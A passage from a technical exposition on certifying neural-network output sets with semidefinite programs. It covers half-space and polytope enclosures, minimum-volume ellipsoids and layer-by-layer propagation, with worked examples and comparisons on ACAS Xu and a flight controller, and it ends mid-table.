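To check a linear safety requirement, the best directions are the requirement's normals. By the argument about sums, no other directions can imply a better bound on the same quantity. For a classifier with ten classes, these are the nine vectors that compare each wrong class with the correct one, so the check takes nine solves, though it may be inconclusive. Minimising d also shows by how much the requirement holds or how far the proof falls short, while a test with fixed d gives only a yes or no.

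Some requirements let the solver choose the direction after all. Khalife and colleagues verify networks from ACAS Xu, a benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance. Two of its requirements state that the first of five outputs is never the smallest, so for every input at least one of the differences y₂ − y₁, …, y₅ − y₁ must be zero or negative. Which one it is may change from input to input, so there may be no single half-space to test. They instead look for nonnegative weights λᵢ, not all zero, with

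λ₁(y₂ − y₁) + λ₂(y₃ − y₁) + λ₃(y₄ − y₁) + λ₄(y₅ − y₁) ≤ 0 on all of X.

If all four differences were positive for some input, this sum would be positive too, so the inequality proves the requirement. The weights determine the direction c. The problem stays convex because the offset is fixed at zero and a linear condition, that the weights add up to 1, excludes the useless solution c = 0. Geometrically, the solver searches for a plane that separates the reachable set from a convex unsafe set. If no such plane exists, Khalife and colleagues split the input set and try again on each part. They verified both requirements this way on every network to which those requirements apply.

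If the goal is a picture of the whole reachable set, or an enclosure for a later computation, the normals can't be copied from a requirement and have to be chosen. The coordinate directions ±eᵢ are the simplest choice. They take 2n_y solves and give a range for each output, but the ranges don't show how the outputs vary together. For example, a rectangle 10 units long and 1 unit wide, tilted by 45°, has an area of 10, but the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes has an area of 60.5.

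Adding the diagonals ±eᵢ ± eⱼ gives the octagon that Hu and colleagues use for a system with two state variables. The octagon encloses the tilted rectangle exactly, but it would not if the tilt were 22.5°. For n_y outputs, there are 2n_y² axis and diagonal directions in total, or 32 for four outputs and 200 for ten.

Another option is to run the network on many sampled inputs and align the box with the principal components of the outputs, the perpendicular axes along which the samples vary most and least. This still takes only 2n_y solves. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) describes such boxes as convenient but warns that they can be too conservative. The largest sampled value of cᵀf(x) is also a lower bound on the true maximum, so d exceeds the true maximum by at most the difference between d and that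 sampled value.

Entesari and Fazlyab themselves derive the directions from the network's weights. They start with the normals of the input polytope Cx ≤ d and carry them forward one layer at a time:

1. For a linear layer z = Wx + b, they replace C with CW†, where W† is the pseudoinverse of W. If W is invertible, this is exact, because substituting x = W⁻¹(z − b) into Cx ≤ d gives the image's true normals.
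2. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, its image is flat. The singular value decomposition of W gives the directions in which the image has no width, and they add each of these with both signs.
3. After a ReLU layer, they add the directions −eᵢ, because the function can cut the set off along the planes yᵢ = 0.
4. At the end, they drop one of any two directions that nearly coincide (a cosine above 0.98 in their experiments).

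If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, many inputs lead to the same output, and the directions CW† are only a heuristic.

In the two-neuron example, the rule starts with the input interval's directions, 1 and −1. The linear layer z = (x, −x) turns them into multiples of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Since z₁ + z₂ is always zero, the second step adds (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the ReLU step adds (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Three of these six directions are the normals of the triangle and the other three are redundant, so the rule produces the convex hull without using any information about the outputs.

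Using more directions requires solving more optimisation problems. On a small control problem with two state variables, Entesari and Fazlyab solved 74, compared with 24 for each of the other methods they tested. Their sets were considerably tighter but took about 10 seconds to compute, instead of 1 to 6. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, they solved 426 problems over twelve time steps, compared with 144 and 192 for the other methods. These times do not indicate how long DeepSDP would take, because they computed the offsets with a branch-and-bound search that repeatedly splits the input box, while DeepSDP uses a semidefinite program. Their rule for choosing directions still applies to DeepSDP, since it uses only the weights and the input polytope.

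### From random networks to a flight controller

Fazlyab and colleagues computed the first DeepSDP polygons in 2019, for random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one to four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The input set was a box extending 0.1 to either side of (1, 1) in each coordinate. Because the networks had only two inputs, they could find the true output set by exhaustive search. They plotted it with DeepSDP's polygon and the one from the earlier semidefinite program of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. DeepSDP's polygon was tighter, especially for the deeper networks.

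The paper doesn't report areas for the plotted regions, but it does compare the two programs numerically on single-output networks. With one hidden layer, their average upper bounds differed by only 0.01. With five, the average was 218.8 for DeepSDP and 266.3 for the earlier program. Computing one DeepSDP bound took 0.8 seconds with one layer and 165 seconds with five. At those speeds, an octagon would take about 7 seconds with one layer and 22 minutes with five.

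Khalife and colleagues have since applied the method to a trained flight controller from *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025). Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues trained this neural network to keep a small uncrewed aircraft on a given path while an adversary disturbed the simulated aerodynamics. The network has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and four outputs. The inputs include tracking errors, recent commands and the distance of each actuator from its limits. The outputs are corrections to the elevator, aileron, rudder and throttle commands.

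These neurons use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, so the ReLU facts do not apply. Khalife and colleagues instead describe the tanh curve with nine quadratic inequalities. One is 1 − y² ≥ 0. They fitted the other eight to sampled points, then proved that each holds for all neuron inputs between −20 and 20, a range that includes every neuron input possible in this network. The input and output blocks work as before. The input set is the full cube [−1, 1]²⁷, and each output direction takes one solve.

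They used 180 directions in the plane of the first two outputs and another 180 in the plane of the last two. Each solve took about 0.08 seconds. They compared the result with three other tools: CORA, which propagates zonotopes through the network; NNV, a verification toolbox for neural networks; and α-CROWN, which bounds each neuron by linear functions and tunes their slopes.

| Method | Total time | How much looser its bounds are |
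|---|---|---|
| Khalife and colleagues | 28.5 s | – |
| α-CROWN | 3.6 s | about 1.2% |
| NNV | 18.6 s | about 6.4% |
| CORA | 0.19 s | no average given |

The semidefinite program gave the tightest bounds on average, but they were only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's and took eight times as long to compute. α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier from the same family as α-CROWN, independently confirmed the bounds. Given enough time, such a verifier can also tighten bounds by splitting the problem into cases.

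With 180 directions, hardly any of the remaining looseness comes from the polygon's corners. For a disc, 180 equally spaced tangents add 0.01% to the area. Sixteen tangents per plane would add 1.3%, and computing them for both planes would take less than 3 seconds at 0.08 seconds each. The controller's output sets are not discs, but a few dozen directions would probably have given nearly the same polygons.

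The choice of input set may matter more. The cube treats all 27 inputs as independent, although some are linked. For example, an actuator's distance from its limit depends on the command it has received. The cube therefore contains inputs that can never occur in flight, and the polygons must also cover the outputs for those inputs.

The two polygons also do not capture any relation between outputs in different planes, such as elevator and throttle. Covering all six pairs of outputs with 180 directions each would take 1,080 solves, or about 86 seconds. Even then, each direction would involve at most two outputs, so the polytope could be much larger than the convex hull of the four-dimensional reachable set.

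## Enclosing the outputs in a minimum-volume ellipsoid

The aim is to find the ellipsoid of smallest volume that contains every output. A single optimisation problem can find its centre, orientation and axis lengths together, so no one has to choose directions beforehand, as they must for an enclosing polytope.

### From convex geometry to control

Every bounded convex set with interior points has exactly one enclosing ellipsoid of minimum volume, as Fritz John proved in 1948. Mathematicians call it the Löwner-John ellipsoid. (Some texts call it the Löwner ellipsoid and use "John ellipsoid" for the largest ellipsoid inside the set.)

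How hard it is to compute the minimum-volume ellipsoid containing a set depends on how the set is described. The problem is convex for a polytope given by its corners, with one constraint per corner, but NP-hard for a polytope given by linear inequalities. In the second case, even checking that a given ellipsoid contains the polytope means maximising a convex quadratic function over the polytope. A reachable set is harder still, since only the network and the input set describe it.

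Control engineers have used enclosing ellipsoids since the late 1960s, when Schweppe used them to track the possible states of a system with bounded disturbances. By 1994, researchers had expressed several problems of finding such ellipsoids as linear matrix inequalities. To enclose a union of ellipsoids, they applied the S-lemma to each one separately, which gives the smallest enclosing ellipsoid. To enclose an intersection, they combined several inequalities with the S-procedure, which gives an enclosing ellipsoid but not always the smallest.

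El Ghaoui and Calafiore (2001), in *Robust filtering for discrete-time systems with bounded noise and parametric uncertainty*, use this approach to predict the state of an uncertain system by computing a minimal ellipsoid of states consistent with the measurements. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2004), in *Ellipsoidal Bounds for Uncertain Linear Equations and Dynamical Systems*, treat such problems as linear equations with uncertain coefficients. The computing time of their method grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns.

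A small example from Calafiore and El Ghaoui, in *Bounding the Solution Set of Uncertain Linear Equations*, shows that the result may not be the smallest ellipsoid. They enclose all solutions x of

[1+0.2δ₁ 0.5δ₂; −0.5δ₂ 1−0.2δ₁] x = [1; 1] with |δ₁| ≤ 1 and |δ₂| ≤ 1.

Their program returns an ellipse with centre (0.859, 0.859) and semi-axes of 0.84 and 0.46. But an ellipse with centre (0.85, 0.85), the same axis directions and semi-axes of 0.85 and 0.30 also contains every solution and has only about two thirds of the area. They therefore describe their ellipsoid as optimal "in the sense of the sufficient condition", and the same qualification applies to neural networks.

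### The output block for an ellipsoid

The claim is now that every output y = f(x) satisfies ‖Ay + b‖₂ ≤ 1, as in the encoding of an ellipsoidal input set. Squaring gives ‖Ay + b‖₂² − 1 ≤ 0, which is [x; y; 1]ᵀS[x; y; 1] ≤ 0 with

S = [0 0 0; 0 A² Ab; 0 bᵀA bᵀb−1].

A is symmetric and positive definite. This doesn't exclude any ellipsoids, because any invertible matrix is a symmetric positive definite matrix followed by a rotation or reflection, and neither changes lengths.

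If the safe set is a given ellipsoid, A and b are known, so S is a constant matrix and the safety test is an LMI. Finding the smallest ellipsoid requires solving for A and b. S then contains the products A², Ab and bᵀb, so the matrix inequality is no longer linear in the unknowns.

### Restoring linearity with the Schur complement

In their 2019 paper on probabilistic verification, Fazlyab and colleagues solved this problem for networks with one hidden layer. The same steps work for any number of layers with the stacked vector v = [x; x¹; …; xᴸ; 1].

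The vector Ay + b is linear in v. Substituting y = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ gives

Ay + b = AWᴸxᴸ + (Abᴸ + b) = Fᵀv,

where bᴸ is the bias of the last layer and b belongs to the ellipsoid. F has one column per output. Its rows are zero except for the block (Wᴸ)ᵀA, next to the last hidden layer, and the final row (Abᴸ + b)ᵀ. No two unknowns are multiplied together, so F is affine in (A, b).

Let e be the vector with a 1 in the last place and zeros elsewhere, so that eᵀv = 1. Then

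‖Ay + b‖₂² − 1 = vᵀ(FFᵀ − eeᵀ)v,

which means that M_out(S) = FFᵀ − eeᵀ. Collecting everything else in N = M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) − eeᵀ turns the safety test into

N + FFᵀ ⪯ 0.

N is affine in the multipliers, so FFᵀ is the only nonlinear term. To remove it, add a second vector w with one entry per output and complete the square:

vᵀNv + 2wᵀFᵀv − wᵀw = vᵀ(N + FFᵀ)v − ‖w − Fᵀv‖₂².

If N + FFᵀ is negative semidefinite, the right-hand side is never positive. Conversely, if the left-hand side is never positive, choosing w = Fᵀv shows that vᵀ(N + FFᵀ)v is never positive either. The left-hand side is the quadratic form of a larger matrix, so the safety test is equivalent to

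[N F; Fᵀ −I] ⪯ 0.

This is an LMI in A, b and all the multipliers. N + FFᵀ is the *Schur complement* of the block −I in the larger matrix, which has one more row and column than N for each output.

The original problem is already convex in A and b, because its condition has exactly the same solutions in the same unknowns as the condition in the new convex program. The reformulation only puts the condition in a form that a semidefinite solver accepts. The DeepSDP paper by Fazlyab and colleagues, however, describes the original problem as nonconvex and the new one as an equivalent convex program. The search for a polytope with free directions, by contrast, is nonconvex.

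### The log-determinant objective

Every point of the ellipsoid has the form y = A⁻¹(u − b) with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, so its volume is the volume of the unit ball divided by det A. Minimising the volume is the same as maximising det A, or minimising −log det A. The logarithm matters because log det A is a concave function of a positive definite matrix, while det A in general is not. The complete problem is

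minimise −log det A subject to [N F; Fᵀ −I] ⪯ 0,

over A, b and the multipliers. The objective isn't linear, so strictly speaking this is a determinant-maximisation problem instead of a semidefinite program. The same kind of interior-point method solves both.

The formula also shows why the smallest enclosing ellipsoid of a set is unique. Suppose (A₁, b₁) and (A₂, b₂) describe two smallest ellipsoids. By the triangle inequality, the averages of A₁ and A₂ and of b₁ and b₂ also describe an ellipsoid that contains the set. If A₁ and A₂ differ, its volume is smaller than theirs, because log det is strictly concave. If A₁ = A₂ = A but b₁ and b₂ differ, every point of the set satisfies

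‖Ay + (b₁ + b₂)/2‖₂² ≤ 1 − ¼‖b₁ − b₂‖₂²,

so there is room to shrink the averaged ellipsoid. Both cases contradict the assumption that the two were smallest. Averaging the certificates in the same way shows that the program's optimal ellipsoid is unique too.

The volume objective fails when the outputs lie on a line or plane. If a single hidden neuron h feeds two outputs, y = (h, 2h), then 2y₁ − y₂ is always zero, so the ellipse can become arbitrarily thin in that direction and −log det A has no minimum. The same happens whenever the rows of Wᴸ are linearly dependent, as they always are when the last hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are outputs. Dropping the dependent outputs or putting an upper limit on A fixes the problem.

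### The smallest ellipsoid that the program can certify

The program minimises volume over the ellipsoids that have a certificate. Some ellipsoids contain f(X) but have no certificate, and the Löwner-John ellipsoid of the outputs may be one of them.

The single neuron y = max(0, x) with x in [−1, 1] shows how large the difference can be. Its outputs fill [0, 1], and in one dimension an ellipsoid is an interval, so the smallest enclosing ellipsoid is [0, 1] itself, with A = 2 and b = −1. The program returns [−1, 1], which is twice as long. The certificate for [−1, 1] is

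y² − 1 + (1 − x²) + 2(xy − y²) = −(x − y)².

To see that no shorter interval has a certificate, take any interval [l, u]. Its claim is A²(y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0, so a certificate consists of multipliers with

γ(1 − x²) + λ(xy − y²) + ν(y − x) + ηy + A²(y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0 for all x and y.

The first three terms vanish at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which leaves η + A²(1 − l)(1 − u) ≤ 0 at the first point and −η + A²(1 + l)(1 + u) ≤ 0 at the second. Adding these inequalities cancels η and gives A²(2 + 2lu) ≤ 0, so lu ≤ −1. Any such interval [l, u] has length at least 2, and only [−1, 1] has length exactly 2.

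The point (−1, −1) isn't an input-output pair of the network, since the neuron outputs 0 for x = −1. But together with (1, 1), it satisfies all the constraints on average. The mean of y is 0, so y ≥ 0 holds on average.

The same neuron caused no trouble for half-spaces, where two solves gave exactly [0, 1]. A half-space claim is linear in y, so a group of points affects it only through the mean output ȳ, and the constraint y ≥ 0 limits that mean directly. For an ellipsoid, the average of the claim over a group is

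average of ‖Ay + b‖₂² = ‖Aȳ + b‖₂² + average of ‖A(y − ȳ)‖₂².

The last term measures how far the points spread around their mean. A certified ellipsoid must leave room for this spread, even when it comes from points that the network cannot produce. In the example, the mean is 0, but the outputs 1 and −1 each lie a distance of 1 from it.

Adding the constraint y(1 − y) ≥ 0 limits the spread. It holds because the preliminary interval pass already shows that y lies in [0, 1], and it fails on average for the two points, where its mean is −1. With multiplier 4, it certifies the correct interval:

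(2y − 1)² − 1 + 4y(1 − y) = 0.

Multiplying the neuron constraint y ≥ 0 by the input bound 1 − x ≥ 0 has the same effect, because y² = xy implies y(1 − x) = y(1 − y).

Fazlyab and colleagues give a general constraint of this type for activation functions with known bounds, but neither of their two 2019 papers includes it among the constraints for ReLUs. For an ellipsoidal output set, the constraint y(u − y) ≥ 0 is worth adding for every neuron that can switch, where u is the neuron's upper bound from the interval pass. This takes one more multiplier per neuron.

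### Two neurons and an ellipse

The one-neuron example is a weak test of the repair in general, because the added constraint is the answer itself. A better test is the earlier L-shaped reachable set of y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x) for x in [−1, 1]. Its convex hull is a triangle, and the smallest ellipse containing that triangle has an area of 1.21.

Without range constraints, the program returns the ellipse

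⅔(y₁ + y₂)² + (2/9)(y₁ − y₂)² ≤ 1,

whose area is 4.08. The certificate adds the input constraint and 4/3 times each neuron's equation to the claim:

(1 − x²) + (4/3)(xy₁ − y₁²) + (4/3)(−xy₂ − y₂²) + ⅔(y₁ + y₂)² + (2/9)(y₁ − y₂)² − 1 = −(x − ⅔(y₁ − y₂))².

Four points show that no smaller ellipse has a certificate:

| x | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.18 |
| −1 | −0.32 | 1.18 |
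| −1 | −1.18 | 0.32 |

These points satisfy every constraint on average, including the pairwise constraint linking the two neurons, so the average of ‖Ay + b‖₂² over them must be at most 1 for any certified ellipse. The mean output is zero, so this average equals ‖b‖₂² plus the trace of ACA, where C is the average of yyᵀ and has determinant 27/64. The trace of ACA is therefore at most 1. A 2 × 2 positive definite matrix with a trace of at most 1 has a determinant of at most 1/4, so (det A)² · 27/64 ≤ 1/4, and the ellipse's area, π/det A, is at least 4.08.

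Now add y₁(1 − y₁) ≥ 0 and y₂(1 − y₂) ≥ 0. The program's ellipse becomes

(4/3)(y₁ + y₂ − ¾)² + (8/9)(y₁ − y₂)² ≤ 1,

with the certificate

¼(1 − x²) + ⅔(xy₁ − y₁²) + ⅔(−xy₂ − y₂²) + 2y₁(1 − y₁) + 2y₂(1 − y₂) + (4/3)(y₁ + y₂ − ¾)² + (8/9)(y₁ − y₂)² − 1 = −¼(x − (4/3)(y₁ − y₂))².

| Enclosure of the L-shaped set | Area |
|---|---|
| Triangle from three half-spaces | 0.50 |
| Smallest enclosing ellipse | 1.21 |
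| Program with range constraints | 1.44 |
| Program without range constraints | 4.08 |

The range constraints reduce the excess area over the smallest ellipse from 238% to 19%. The rest of the excess remains because the program does not use the relation x = y₁ − y₂, which always holds in this network.

The example also suggests another way to compute a tight ellipse. Three half-space solves, without any range constraints, give the triangle exactly, and the smallest ellipse through its three corners is the Löwner-John ellipse of the outputs. With two or three output dimensions, it may be better to compute a polytope and then fit an ellipsoid around its corners. With many, this becomes impractical because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension.

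### Confidence ellipsoids for random inputs

Fazlyab and colleagues developed the ellipsoid program for networks with random inputs. It takes a p-level confidence ellipsoid for the input and computes one for the output.

They tested the method on random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and two outputs. The input set was the 95% confidence ellipse of the Gaussian input described earlier. For each network they plotted the certified output ellipse twice, once with 10,000 sampled outputs and once with the exact image of the input ellipse. They report no areas, coverage rates or solution times, so the experiment shows that the method works on small networks but doesn't measure how loose the certified ellipses are.

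Even a perfect enclosure of the image may be larger than necessary to contain the output with the desired probability. For the single neuron with a standard normal input, the image of the 95% interval is [0, 1.96], but the output lies in the shorter interval [0, 1.645] with probability 0.95 because half of all inputs give an output of 0. Without the range constraint, the program returns [−1.96, 1.96], which is more than twice as long as [0, 1.645]. The range constraint reduces the result to [0, 1.96], and the remaining excess comes from choosing the confidence region in the input space.

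*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) replaces the probability with worst-case conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average loss over the worst share ε of cases, and the worst-case version takes the largest such average over every distribution with the given mean and covariance. The inequality yᵀE⁻¹y ≤ 1, which defines the output ellipsoid, then has to hold on average over the worst share ε of cases for every such distribution.

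Kishida fixes the ellipsoid's centre at the origin and uses the matrix E⁻¹ as the unknown. The expression yᵀE⁻¹y − 1 is linear in E⁻¹, so the program doesn't need a Schur complement, which would enlarge its matrix. The same simplification works for any fixed centre, such as the mean of some sampled outputs, but a badly placed centre makes the ellipsoid larger. For the single neuron, the shortest interval centred at zero that contains all outputs is [−1, 1], whatever constraints the program includes.

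In the experiment, a network with three hidden neurons controls a system with two state variables, and the program encloses the next state. Kishida compares the risk-based ellipses with the confidence ellipses of Fazlyab and colleagues and finds them identical when ε = 1 − p. They match because both methods give the same squared radius, n/ε in units of the covariance, when the shape of the input ellipsoid is fixed and only its size can vary. The risk-based method differs for other input shapes, such as polytopes.

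Both methods can produce very large regions because they allow for every distribution with the same covariance. For example, inputs drawn uniformly from the unit disc have covariance ¼I. The 90% region for that covariance is a disc of radius √5 ≈ 2.24, which has five times the area of the unit disc, even though the unit disc contains all the inputs. With heavy-tailed inputs, however, some of Kishida's samples still fell outside the ellipses, as the guarantee allows.

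### Other measures of size

Volume is not always the right thing to minimise. An ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.05 has half the area of a unit disc, but it extends 10 units from its centre. The longest axis is more relevant to how far a vehicle can stray from a planned position.

The longest semi-axis is 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A. The solver minimises it by maximising λ subject to A ⪰ λI, which is a semidefinite program because the objective is linear. Minimising the trace of the shape matrix Σ = A⁻² is a compromise between minimising the volume and minimising the longest axis. The trace is the sum of the squared semi-axes, so it gives long axes more weight but still includes shorter ones. Both measures also work for flat sets, for which the volume objective has no minimum.

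The choice of minimum-volume ellipsoid does not depend on the outputs' units. If one output changes from metres to millimetres, every ellipsoid's volume grows by the same factor, so the smallest one stays the smallest. The trace and the longest axis give far more weight to the rescaled output, so minimising them may return a different ellipsoid. The outputs should therefore have comparable scales if the objective is the trace or the longest axis.

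The choice of unknowns also matters. Calafiore and El Ghaoui use the shape matrix Σ and offer its trace and log-determinant as convex measures of size. The trace is linear in Σ, but log det Σ is concave, so minimising it directly over Σ is not a convex problem. They later eliminate Σ, which makes the problem convex. Using A as the unknown avoids the issue from the start.

For some simple sets, the best trace has a formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) encloses the sum of two ellipsoids, for example the possible states of a system plus the possible noise. If both have their centre at zero and their shape matrices are Σ₁ and Σ₂, then for every β > 0 the ellipsoid with shape matrix

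(1 + 1/β)Σ₁ + (1 + β)Σ₂

contains every sum of a point from the first and a point from the second. The choice β = √(tr Σ₁/tr Σ₂) gives the smallest trace in this family. It takes almost no computation, but another β may give a smaller volume.

A ball is the simplest enclosure because it has only a centre and a radius. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), a method that combines fast linear bounds with the tightness of semidefinite programming, uses balls for the sets of values inside a network. Its appendix extends the method to axis-aligned ellipsoids and motivates this with the weight matrix [0.5 0.5; 1.5 −0.5], which maps the unit disc to a tilted ellipse with semi-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc around that ellipse has 2.62 times its area. The smallest axis-aligned ellipse still has 1.62 times its area because it ignores the tilt.

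### One ellipsoid or many half-spaces

Half-spaces are the better choice for a linear safety requirement. An ellipsoid with centre m and shape matrix Σ implies the bound cᵀy ≤ cᵀm + √(cᵀΣc), but solving for the direction c directly never gives a looser bound. This is because, by the S-lemma, the half-space claim follows from the ellipsoid claim with a single multiplier, and multiplying the ellipsoid's certificate by that multiplier gives a certificate for the half-space. The direct bound can be much tighter. For the single neuron, solving directly gives y ≥ 0, while the ellipsoid gives only y ≥ −1.

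An ellipsoid is more useful when the outputs vary together in a way not known in advance. The smallest ellipse around the tilted 10-by-1 rectangle has an area of 15.7, compared with 60.5 for the box with sides parallel to the axes, and the solver finds the tilt automatically. A box aligned with the rectangle would be smaller still, but someone would first have to find its directions.

The ellipsoid's advantage grows with the number of outputs. An ellipsoid in n_y dimensions has n_y(n_y + 3)/2 unknowns, or 27 for six outputs, and one solve finds them all, while a polytope with all axis and diagonal directions would need 72 solves. Hu and colleagues therefore use polygons for their system with two state variables and ellipsoids for a quadrotor with six, which is controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The ellipsoids were tight enough to prove that the quadrotor reaches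 a target region within one second and stays within its limits on the way.

The two kinds of enclosure can be combined, because if an ellipsoid and some half-spaces all contain the reachable set, so does their intersection. For the single neuron, intersecting [−1, 1] with the half-space y ≥ 0 gives the exact set [0, 1].

Most recent work on quadratic constraints for networks still computes polytopes. Khalife and colleagues note that their tighter constraints for activation functions also work with ellipsoidal output sets, but they computed only polygons for the flight controller. Better constraints could help ellipsoids even more than half-spaces, because an ellipsoid also grows with the spread of outputs that the constraints allow but the network cannot produce.

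Another option is to enclose the outputs in a curved set more flexible than an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid is the set where a convex quadratic polynomial stays below some level. Convex polynomials of higher degree would give more flexible sets, but *Generalized Ellipsoids* (2024) notes that those of degree four or more have no tractable description unless P = NP, so an optimiser cannot search over all of them efficiently. The paper instead proposes a family of convex sets described by polynomial inequalities, with one class for each degree d. The ordinary ellipsoids are the case d = 0.

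## Sets passed between layers and time steps

DeepSDP puts the whole network into one matrix inequality, so the program grows with every layer. We can instead handle one layer at a time. We enclose the outputs of the first layer in a simple set, encode that set as the input set of the second layer, enclose the second layer's outputs, and so on. If every set contains all the outputs that its layer can produce from the previous set, the last set contains f(X). For a controller that runs repeatedly, the same procedure works with time steps in place of layers.

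Each program in such a chain is small, but the enclosure passed to the next one usually contains points that the layer cannot produce. The next step must treat these points as possible inputs and adds extra points of its own, so the error can grow from step to step. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) uses the term more narrowly, for the accuracy lost when a box encloses a set that is not a box.

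Rotating a square shows how the error builds up. A rotation by 45° turns [−1, 1]² into a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond is [−√2, √2]², which has twice the area of the square. Rotating this box by 45° and enclosing the result in a box again gives [−2, 2]². The two rotations together make a quarter turn, which maps the original square onto itself, so the final box has four times the area of the true set.

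How much a step loses depends on the shape. Take the two neurons y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x) again, with x in [−1, 1], and let the network's output be their sum, which equals |x|. The true maximum is 1. If we pass only a set of pairs (y₁, y₂) to the output layer, the best possible bound is the largest sum in that set:

| Set passed to the output layer | Bound on y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|
| Box [0, 1]² | 2 |
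| Ellipse from the program with range constraints | 1.62 |
| Smallest ellipse around the outputs | 1.33 |
| Triangle with the face direction (1, 1) | 1 |

One program for the whole network also proves the bound of 1. The triangle gives the same bound because one of its directions is the combination that the output layer computes.

### Boxes from interval propagation

Suppose the activations of one layer lie in a box with centre m and half-widths r. The inputs to the next layer's neurons then lie in a box with centre Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives a box that contains the next layer's activations. This takes two matrix-vector products per layer, about as much work as running the network twice.

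The formula treats every neuron as able to reach its worst value at the same time as all the others, which makes the bounds very loose in deep networks. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) analyses this effect for a chain of k random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. If the input set is the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, the true range of each output has a half-width of about √(2n/π), however long the chain is. Interval propagation multiplies the half-width by that factor at every layer, which gives about (√(2n/π))ᵏ. For n = 100 and five layers, the true half-width is about 8 and the computed one is about 32,000.

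A ball gives a much tighter bound on the same chain. The cube lies in a ball of radius √n = 10, and orthogonal matrices map that ball onto itself, so every output lies in [−10, 10] after any number of layers. The ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so adding ReLU layers would not enlarge the ball either.

Krukowski and colleagues avoid wrapping in linear layers by using affine arithmetic, which represents each neuron as a linear function of shared variables between −1 and 1. The resulting sets are zonotopes, so linear layers map them exactly. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative is not linear, so they approximate it by a linear function and add one new variable for the error. They also tested doubletons, which store the accumulated errors in a separate coordinate system that rotates with the set. Researchers developed doubletons to enclose the solutions of differential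 equations, where wrapping was already a known problem. The two methods gave bounds of similar size, but affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks.

### Ellipsoids and the problem of widening layers

The off-diagonal entries of an ellipsoid's shape matrix Σ describe how neurons vary together. A linear layer maps an ellipsoid exactly to another ellipsoid, so all the wrapping happens at the ReLUs. If the activations fill an ellipsoid with centre μ and shape matrix Σ, the next layer's neuron inputs fill one with centre Wμ + b and shape matrix WΣWᵀ.

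In their 2019 work on random inputs, Fazlyab and colleagues proposed applying their ellipsoid program for one hidden layer repeatedly in this way. They require that no layer be wider than the one before it and that every weight matrix have full rank. The reason is that the input encoding contains the inverse of the shape matrix, so WΣWᵀ must be positive definite. For any vector v,

vᵀ(WΣWᵀ)v = (Wᵀv)ᵀΣ(Wᵀv),

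and since Σ is positive definite, this is zero exactly when Wᵀv = 0. If the layer widens, W has more rows than columns, so Wᵀv = 0 always has a nonzero solution. The combination vᵀz of the neuron inputs z is then the same at every point of the ellipsoid. The set has no width in that direction, its shape matrix has no inverse, and the minimum-volume objective breaks down as well.

The two-neuron network is the simplest case. Its single input x becomes the two neuron inputs (x, −x), which always add up to zero, so they fill a line segment in the plane. With Σ = 1, the shape matrix is

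WΣWᵀ = [1 −1; −1 1],

whose determinant is zero.

This condition excludes many ordinary networks. Even the small controllers that Hu and colleagues analyse widen from 2 inputs to 10 neurons and from 6 inputs to 32. When the condition fails, Fazlyab and colleagues return to the single large program. They test only networks with one hidden layer, so their experiments do not show how quickly the ellipsoids would grow in a deeper network.

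The widening problem depends on where we split the chain of computations. If we enclose the activations instead of the neuron inputs, the weight matrix stays in the next program's neuron constraints, which do not require an inverse. In the example, the neuron inputs fill a flat segment, but the activations form the L-shaped set, which has a proper enclosing ellipse.

Activations can still be flat in two cases. The outputs of a widening layer lie in a lower-dimensional plane if all its neurons stay on, and a neuron that stays off outputs exactly 0. The second case can occur even when every weight matrix has full rank. The remedy for both, as for flat input ellipsoids, is to write the set as the image of a lower-dimensional ball.

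### Polytope propagation on the aircraft networks

A polytope can record relations between neurons in any directions one chooses to compute. Khalife and colleagues use polytopes on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. They use the polytopes to tighten the neuron ranges, then use those ranges in a final program for the whole network rather than cutting it into separate programs. Since the polytopes only add valid facts, they cannot loosen the final bound.

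The procedure repeats four steps at each hidden layer:

1. Choose a list of directions in the space of the layer's activations.
2. Solve one semidefinite program per direction to find how far the activations can extend.
3. Over the resulting polytope, find the smallest and largest input of each neuron in the next layer, which takes two linear programs per neuron.
4. Intersect these ranges with those from interval propagation, and remove every neuron that turns out to be always off. Neurons that are always on become linear.

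The directions always include ±eᵢ for each neuron, which alone give only a box. For ACAS Xu, Khalife and colleagues added the 25 right-singular vectors of the next weight matrix with the largest singular values. The next layer stretches these directions most, so loose bounds along them would introduce the most error.

The neuron ranges were on average 39.3% narrower than those from interval propagation at the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower at the sixth. This growing difference is consistent with the wrapping effect, since interval boxes accumulate more error with depth. Adding the pairwise directions ±eᵢ ± eⱼ made the ranges at the deepest layer 96–98% narrower but required more computation.

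The output ranges also improved. The table below gives their average widths over the ACAS Xu networks for the input set of the benchmark's first property. The first three rows are versions of the semidefinite program. "Coupled neurons" means the program also includes constraints linking groups of up to ten ReLUs.

| Method | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ |
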